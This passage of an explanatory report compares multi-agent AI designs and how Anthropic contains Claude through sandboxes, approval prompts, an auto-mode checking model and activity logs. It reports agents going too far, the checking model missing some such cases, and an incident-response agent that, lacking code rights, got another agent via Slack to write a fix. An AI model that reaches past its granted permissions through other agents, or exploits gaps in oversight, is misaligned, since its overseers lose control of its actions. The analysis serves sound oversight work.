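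Much of the gain probably comes from doing more work. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, so dividing the work among agents nearly quadruples token use. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. A fairer test would let the single agent use as many tokens as the multi-agent system, though it might fill its context first.

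In early versions, the lead agent started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist or distracted each other with updates. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded with more detailed task descriptions and rules about how much effort to use, such as one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact.

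The lead agent couldn't redirect sub-agents while they worked, the sub-agents couldn't coordinate with each other, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. Small changes to the lead agent changed the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably.

For a reviewer, it matters most that the citations are added after the claims are written. The citation agent may find a passage that supports a claim even if the claim came from a different page or from the model's training. The citation then helps the reviewer check the claim but gives little evidence of what the claim was based on. Anthropic also recommends letting sub-agents save their results as files and pass the lead agent a reference, so that details don't get lost in retelling. A reviewer could then open the sub-agent's file and compare it with the lead agent's version.

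### Why a shorter context can help

Suppose ten sub-agents each read 40,000 tokens of web pages and return 1,000 tokens of findings. The lead agent receives 10,000 tokens. A single agent would have to read all 400,000, twice the limit at which Anthropic's software starts truncating the context.

Models can also make worse decisions as their contexts grow, even well below the limit, a problem engineers call "context rot". Attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others, has a fixed number of components. According to Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, important details may therefore not fully influence the model's decisions once its context holds hours of files, commands and abandoned ideas. Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

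Yan uses this to explain why Cognition's reviewing agent works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request by Devin, and about 58% of them are severe. But Yan gives no matching figure for a reviewer with the full history, so these numbers don't show how much the short context contributes. A clean start also removes the reasoning that led to a mistake and any bad instruction from the user. The controlled tests of fresh review sessions described in the section on Codex didn't vary context length separately either.

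### Decisions that the other agents can't see

Yan (2025) argued against dividing work among agents at all in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, which appeared the day before Anthropic's post and ten months before he praised clean contexts for reviewers. His example is a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One sub-agent gets the moving background, another gets the bird, and a third agent combines the results.

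At first, the sub-agents misunderstand their parts. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. Showing both sub-agents the original request may not be enough to prevent this, because the request is often a long conversation, and the main agent may have learned important details from its own tool calls before it divided the work. Yan therefore recommends sharing the complete record of an agent's work.

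But even with the complete record up to that point, the sub-agents may draw the bird and the background in different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is drawing and nobody chose a style beforehand. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicting decisions give bad results. A reviewer could accept the bird and the background separately and still get a game that looks wrong, much as the two changes to the online shop were each sound on their own but together produced wrong refunds.

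The same can happen when agents only read. For example, one sub-agent might look up a supplier's 2025 sales for the calendar year, while another looks up a competitor's for the financial year that ended in June. Both figures would match their sources, but the lead agent's comparison would be wrong because the periods differ. If the sub-agents return only a number and a link, neither the lead agent nor the reviewer has much reason to suspect the error.

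In 2025, Yan preferred a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to compress the history when it gets too long. Such an agent can keep its later choices consistent with its earlier ones, but its work is harder to review because every step may depend on every earlier one, and the compressed history omits some of what influenced the work. A lead agent could instead state shared decisions, such as "use calendar years", in each task description. A reviewer can then check these declared inputs, but this only works for decisions that somebody thought of in advance.

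### Where the two companies stand now

The disagreement was narrower than the titles suggest. Anthropic conceded in its post that most coding has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research has, and that work with many dependencies between agents was a poor fit for multi-agent systems. Yan accepted sub-agents that only answer a well-defined question, and gave Claude Code as an example. Its sub-agents at the time usually investigated something for the main agent and wrote no code.

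Yan still argued for single agents in September 2025, in the jxnl.co interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, where he discussed how information gets lost between agents. By April 2026 he had revised this position. Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but only one makes changes while the others advise. He thinks arbitrary networks of agents negotiating with each other are mostly a distraction.

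How much context a helper agent should get depends on its job. The code reviewer starts with none of the coding agent's history, and the coding agent uses the user's instructions to decide which of the problems the reviewer reports to act on. A stronger model that advises a weaker one works best with a full copy of the weaker model's context, because the weaker model may fail to pick out the details that matter.

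Cognition now also lets a manager agent split a larger job among other copies of Devin and coordinate them. Yan reports that the managers gave overly detailed orders without knowing the code well, wrongly assumed that the other agents shared their knowledge, and didn't pass on discoveries between agents unless engineers specifically worked on this. He also notes that Anthropic has started a trial in which its smaller models can consult its larger ones. That is more like Cognition's advisers than the parallel researchers of 2025.

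### The same tasks with five arrangements of agents

Both companies were describing their own products. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared arrangements directly, with the same tools, instructions and overall budget for each. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
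- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the software joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides the task and checks the results, and the agents don't contact each other.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator leads, and the agents can also exchange some messages.

The table shows how two of these arrangements changed the score relative to a single agent.

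| Task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

Across all tasks and arrangements, the average effect of using several agents was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, and none of them needed the others' results. Minecraft planning can't be divided this way. A single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. The centralised system assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which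 every agent could already see, and only the third agent did useful work.

Web research is the task closest to what Anthropic's system does, and the best arrangement for it, debate, gained just 9%. This supports the suspicion that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from a larger budget. But it isn't a fair rebuttal of Anthropic's result, because the trials averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens. Contexts were probably too short for context rot to matter or for a single agent to fill its context window, which are the main reasons to separate contexts.

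Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations in the coding and command-line tests. But those tests used only 20 tasks each, with a typical uncertainty of 20 percentage points either way. The evidence for the statistical term behind the threshold is also only suggestive once the analysis accounts for having just six benchmarks. If the threshold holds, better models should make dividing the work less useful on any given task.

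Adding agents also increases communication. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and the centralised system took about 28. A curve fitted to the results predicts 157 turns for ten agents. In a separate test of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for building applications, where token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents while total use kept rising.

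### How errors spread with and without a coordinator

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator. These figures, estimated from the records of the runs, measure the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the increase in wrong answers. They estimate a much smaller increase in wrong answers, with failure rates 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent. By the average success rates they give, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, independent agents 63.0% and agents with a coordinator 53.7%.

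The breakdown by type of error is more useful to a reviewer:

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Number drifts more than 5% from the true value | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Overlooks something established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Agents misunderstand each other | none | 0% | 1.8% |

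Agents in the centralised system couldn't see each other's work either, so separate contexts don't explain why the independent agents did worse. The centralised system differed in having a coordinator that looked at the results before combining them. Without a coordinator, the reviewer receives several answers joined end to end and has to find the contradictions. The coordinator was best at catching omissions and worst at catching numerical errors, which can look normal. In the hybrid system, misunderstandings between agents rose to 12.4%, so adding more channels between agents also has drawbacks.

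### When separate agents agree

It is risky to count matching answers from three sub-agents as three confirmations, even when they searched separately. As the first section described, when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Agreement between two agents should give a reviewer less confidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents answer questions with four options, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on 1.3%, so about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Suppose instead that when one agent is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that they then pick the same wrong answer in 60% of cases. They are both right on 70% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on 6%. About 8%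 of the agreed answers are then wrong, nearly four times as many, although each agent is still right 80% of the time.

Anthropic's early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce articles to rank high in search results, over lower-ranked academic papers and expert blogs. Every sub-agent did this, so five of them could have agreed on a claim because they had all relied on the same sort of page. Human testers noticed the problem by reading the results, after automated evaluation had missed it, and Anthropic added advice about source quality to the instructions.

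Yan is less concerned, arguing that two agents running the same model are less alike than one person doing both jobs, because their behaviour depends on their contexts and they have no ego to protect. He assumes that any bias they share comes from training, and that training is now good enough that this bias matters little. The bugs that Cognition's reviewer catches show that a second copy of a model can find what the first one missed, but they can't show what both copies miss.

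Using different models only partly solves the problem. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in teams with a coordinator, the teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. A reviewer probably learns more from checking whether the agents used different sources than from checking whether they agreed.

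### Kosmos: many agents and one common record

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, keeps its agents' contexts separate but gives them a shared record (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks, some for agents that analyse the data and some for agents that search the scientific literature. It adds summaries of their results to the shared record, a structured "world model", and uses it to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves about 200 agent sessions, which together execute an average of 42,000 lines of code and read an average of 1,500 papers per run.

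Kosmos can't fetch public datasets for comparison, so the reviewer knows which data the analyses used. Its access to literature isn't limited in this way. Every statement in the final reports links to a paper or to the notebook containing the code and its results.

A common record has the weakness of any shared state, as the hospital agent showed. A wrong summary from the second cycle can influence every task that Kosmos chooses afterwards. The links help a reviewer find the statements that cite a bad analysis, but they don't necessarily show which later analyses Kosmos ran only because of its result.

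### Accuracy by type of statement

To measure accuracy, the researchers took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or to find support for it in the literature. They marked it as supported or refuted without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The paper gives percentages by type of statement, and with 102 statements in total these fit only one set of counts:

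| Type of statement | Supported | Counts implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis, which interprets the two together | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements were the least accurate, at 57.9%, but there were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Some drop is expected. If a synthesis needs one correct analysis and one correct reading of the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both will be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). The lower measured accuracy suggests that combining the results adds errors, but the sample is too small to be sure.

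Mitchener and colleagues blame a tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noticed excessively strong claims. In one of the paper's case studies, for example, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and correctly found that certain building blocks of DNA and RNA had changed. It then concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making new material. But telling these apart requires measurements over time, and the dataset contained only the amounts present at one moment. Rerunning the code would have produced the same numbers, even though they didn't support the conclusion.

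The scientists in the audit tested whether each statement was true, which is in one way more demanding than checking citations. But they didn't test the links. A scientist could count a statement as supported after finding a good paper, even if the paper Kosmos cited didn't support it. A reviewer who relies on the links would need to know how often that happens. The three reports were not a random sample, and most of the senior people behind the study work for Edison Scientific.

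A report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, so at 79.4% accuracy a reviewer should expect 15 to 21 wrong claims per report. Checking everything would take a long time. The researchers estimate that a person would need about four months to do the work of one run, at 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. If the audit is representative, reviewers with little time should start with the synthesis, where 8 of 19 statements were wrong. They should also check the data analyses, where 8 of 55 statements were wrong.

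### What a system has been shown before it makes a discovery

Kosmos reproduced three findings that other scientists had already made. To count this as independent work, a reader has to know that Kosmos didn't already have the answers. Two of the findings were unpublished or had appeared after its models' training data ended, and Kosmos didn't access them during the run. It didn't access the third during the run either, but that finding had been published and may have been in the training data.

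People can also contribute more than the final report shows. For a result about the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, scientists arranged the samples along a timeline before Kosmos received them. After the run, they wrote new titles and summaries for the discoveries they found most coherent, and Kosmos produced the final report from those. These contributions affect how much of the result can be credited to Kosmos, though they don't make it wrong.

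The same question can lead to a dispute over who made a discovery. In a made-up example, a company announces that its agent helped explain how a bacterium survives an antibiotic. A laboratory then says it was already studying the bacterium and had shared its results with the agent.

Both accounts could be true, since "helped to explain" can describe very different contributions. If the laboratory's results already contained the central idea, the agent may have confirmed it or worked out the details. If they contained only unexplained observations, the explanation could be the agent's own. To decide, a reviewer would need to see everything that was in the agent's working context before it first stated the explanation, and could then repeat the work without the laboratory's material. If the agent still reached the explanation, and the reviewer could rule out that the model had learned about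 the laboratory's results in training, those results weren't necessary. If it failed every time, the discovery probably depended on the laboratory's material.

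## Three Anthropic products with different limits on access

Most people who use an agent get whatever limits come with the product rather than designing their own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes three products that run Claude as an agent. The chat service claude.ai can also run code. Claude Code is for programmers and works on their own computers. Cowork does general office work for people who may never have used a command line.

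### What each product can read, change and reach

Claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked before changing a file, running a command or going online. Anthropic then added a sandbox, enforced by the computer's operating system, where Claude can work mostly without asking. The first version of Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could open only a folder the user chose to share.

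The table describes the products as they stood in the May account.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code, sandbox on | Cowork, original version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can read | Files in its container | Files on the user's computer, unless the user blocks them | The chosen folder and a folder of Claude's settings |
| Can change | Files in its container | The project folder | The chosen folder, with options to forbid deletion or all changes |
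| Can reach | Services the user connects | No websites until the user approves them | Approved sites and connected services |
| Survives the session | None of the container's files | Everything saved on the computer | Everything saved in the shared folders |
| User must understand | Nothing about commands | What a command would do, when Claude asks to run it outside the sandbox | Which folder and services to share |
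| The limit prevents | Opening or changing anything on the user's computer | Changing files outside the project, or going online, without permission | Opening the rest of the computer |

The first row matters most to a reviewer. In the earlier example of ten reports from a drive of 400 files, a Cowork user could share a folder containing only the three files that a report needs. The reviewer could then rule out the other 397 as influences on that report. Claude Code's sandbox would stop the agent from changing those 397 files, but by default the agent could still read them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends also blocking reads outside the project folder. It recommends this for security, but the same setting would also reduce the number of files that could have influenced the report.

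Few users are likely to choose that setting to make review easier. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That preference makes sense for preventing damage, since reading a file doesn't alter it.

After Cowork's first version, Anthropic moved the software that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, because any startup failure there made the whole product unusable. According to an Anthropic support page, in local sessions only the code that Claude runs is still inside the virtual machine. When Claude reads a file directly, the application's own permission system enforces the limit, so a reviewer now depends on both that system and the virtual machine.

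Claude Code has a cloud version much like Codex. Anthropic says new Cowork tasks also increasingly run in the cloud, where each session's environment disappears when the session ends. But a Cowork project keeps its own files, instructions and memory, according to Anthropic, so it can have the same risks as the shared memory in the hospital case.

### Fewer requests for approval

Before the sandbox, Claude Code frequently interrupted users to ask for permission. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic reports that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84% in "internal usage", meaning use by Anthropic's own staff.

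A reviewer who judges 16 requests instead of 100 can spend about six times as long on each. The remaining requests are also more likely to deserve the time, because they concern actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that asking a reviewer more often can make the outcome less safe, but this result comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from a test with people.

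Neither of Anthropic's figures shows that the remaining decisions were good. If 93% of the requests were harmless, careful users would also have approved 93%. The 84% is the share of requests that no longer appear, so it doesn't measure how users answer the rest. Suppose a user refused 7 of 100 requests before the sandbox and now sees only 16 of them. If those 16 include all 7 that the user refused, the approval rate falls to 56%. If the sandbox removed bad and harmless requests in equal proportion, the user refuses about one. Either way, checking whether the user refused the right requests requires a set of requests whose correct answers are known.

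### Requests that people should have refused

Anthropic later ran such a test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

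The decline fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The low starting point is more troubling, since even fairly fresh testers missed more than four in five. But they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and programmers may be more careful with their own projects.

The same post reports that users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Users can compare a plan with their goal, whereas a single command may look reasonable in isolation. The 39% rejection rate shows that users don't agree to everything by habit, but it doesn't prove that they spot errors, since they may simply want something different.

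The form of an approval request may matter as much as the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show one raw command line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the software approve actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user would have to open the script to know what they were approving.

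Independent evidence also complicates the idea that fewer requests are better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan (a different Yan from Cognition's co-founder) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day's errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

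| Who decided | Requests per person | Unwanted actions approved when the software asked | Unwanted actions blocked overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Rules that the user wrote beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who wrote rules saw far fewer requests than those who decided everything, and they approved more of the unwanted actions. Most of their rules (114 of 140) made the assistant ask, which postponed the decision. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, so they provide little evidence about fatigue after a hundred requests. They do show that reducing the number of requests doesn't by itself improve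 people's decisions.

People describe their own behavior more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Isolation may also make people less careful: 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and some interviewees said they paid less attention there. This is reasonable if the sandbox works and damage is the only worry, but less so if the user also relies on permission requests to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task.

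### Letting a model approve the actions

Anthropic now addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model checks actions before they run. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and Anthropic said in October that most of its other apps would follow.

The checking model sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

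In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so a person clicking through requests would have stopped very few of them. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

Like Cordon's checks, auto mode doesn't test whether the work is correct, so a reviewer still has to do that.

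### A permitted connection grants everything behind it

Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of permitted addresses as granting Claude every function available at that address. It used to think of the list as places Claude could contact. Suppose a user lets an agent contact a calendar service to look up free times. If the same connection also lets the agent invite people and delete meetings, the user has granted those powers too.

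Such a connection can also remove a limit on what the agent can read. A temporary container holds none of the user's files, but if the user connects it to a company drive, the agent may be able to search the whole drive. The reviewer then has to consider everything the connection can return, even though the container is as isolated as before.

A connection can give an agent access to other agents. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers during technical failures. It could read system logs, use Slack and draft a document, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025 the company gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During one incident, the agent found the cause of the fault and used Slack to ask another agent, which could change code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the pull request before the fix went live.

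Nobody had intended this, but it turned out well and Anthropic now uses it regularly. Someone who reviewed the first agent's permissions would have seen no way for it to get code written, because that depended on which other people and agents were listening on Slack and what they could do.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, explains that administrators can remove single actions from a connection. For example, they can let Cowork draft documents but never send them. Software enforces this narrower limit, which is more dependable than leaving the choice to the agent. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that an agent can't prefer a weaker tool if it doesn't know which of its tools is the most powerful.

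### What isolation takes away

The temporary container in claude.ai has no persistent workspace, so the user has to supply any earlier files the agent still needs. Claude Code's sandbox keeps the files. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

Cowork's virtual machine had a drawback for reviewers. Many companies install monitoring software on their employees' computers. This software can detect that the virtual machine is running but can't monitor what happens inside it, so the company's security team couldn't see what Claude did. Keeping Claude away from the computer limited what could have influenced its work, but also hid part of the record of how it did that work.

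Administrators can export Claude Cowork's logs in OpenTelemetry, a common log format, to the system where their company already investigates incidents. Each tool call has an entry listing the tool's name, the input it received, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and the user and session. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says the logs are available on its Team and Enterprise plans and cover cloud and local sessions.

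These logs only partly replace the lost visibility. Anthropic concedes that retrieving events afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs also come from the product under review, whereas monitoring software observes it from outside. And an entry showing that Claude ran a script may not show which files the script opened, and a reviewer needs that information to determine the dependency set.

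This wasn't enough for some customers. A May 2026 copy of Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warned that missing audit trails made it harder to investigate incidents and meet compliance rules. In July, Clinton acknowledged that Cowork's activity still didn't appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs.

Anthropic has since begun offering fuller records. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a trial service that returns a transcript of each session, including the prompts, the responses and the content of calls to the web and to connected services. These transcripts are much closer to what a reviewer needs because they can show what a search returned as well as that it took place. The trial excludes some versions of Claude Code, including the web version.

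### How much the limits reduce task success

Nearly all the figures about these products come from Anthropic, which sells them. In its posts, the company gives no sample sizes for the 93% and 84% figures and doesn't report how many tasks fail in each product because the agent couldn't reach something it needed. It does report that customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, but those customers chose auto mode themselves, and more pull requests also mean more to review.

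Independent studies have measured how often restrictions in other systems block necessary or harmless work. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or refuse every action refused 5.9% of the necessary ones. When a model handled the easy cases, 3.1% were refused. In the CaMeL tests described earlier, policies stopped about one in four harmless tasks.

An agent that uses less access doesn't always succeed less often. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use no more access than its task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. However, they tested the effect of training rather than of removing access, and they say the training doesn't replace sandboxes or permission checks.

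None of these studies tested claude.ai, Claude Code's sandbox or Cowork, so it is unknown how many tasks fail because of their limits. Comparisons will stay difficult until researchers agree on what to measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria, and proposes measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

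### Whether a person can stay involved at every step

US officials disagreed about this at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because government no longer had the staff, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He wants agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a well-protected network. He wouldn't give an agent his own access rights.

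Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view. "[The] human has always to be in the loop," he said (MeriTalk, 2026). He also wanted agencies to have clear policies and defined workflows before going ahead.

The two may disagree less than they seem to, because a person who reads the agent's report is still involved, just later. Neither offered measurements, but the study with paid testers is evidence against relying on a person to approve each step, at least when the requests are single commands. Rojas's alternative, though, depends on records that people can check afterwards, and Cowork's virtual machine shows that isolation can remove those records unless someone builds a replacement.

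The workload also depends on what the person has to approve. In May, an official at the Department of Transportation argued that some uses of AI would have to run without human approval, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. One of the agencies he works with handles about 500,000 inspections a year. If a person spent one minute approving each finished case, the approvals would take about 8,300 hours a year, which is the work of between four and five full-time employees. If the agent instead asked for approval at ten steps in every case, the agency would need about 46 employees.
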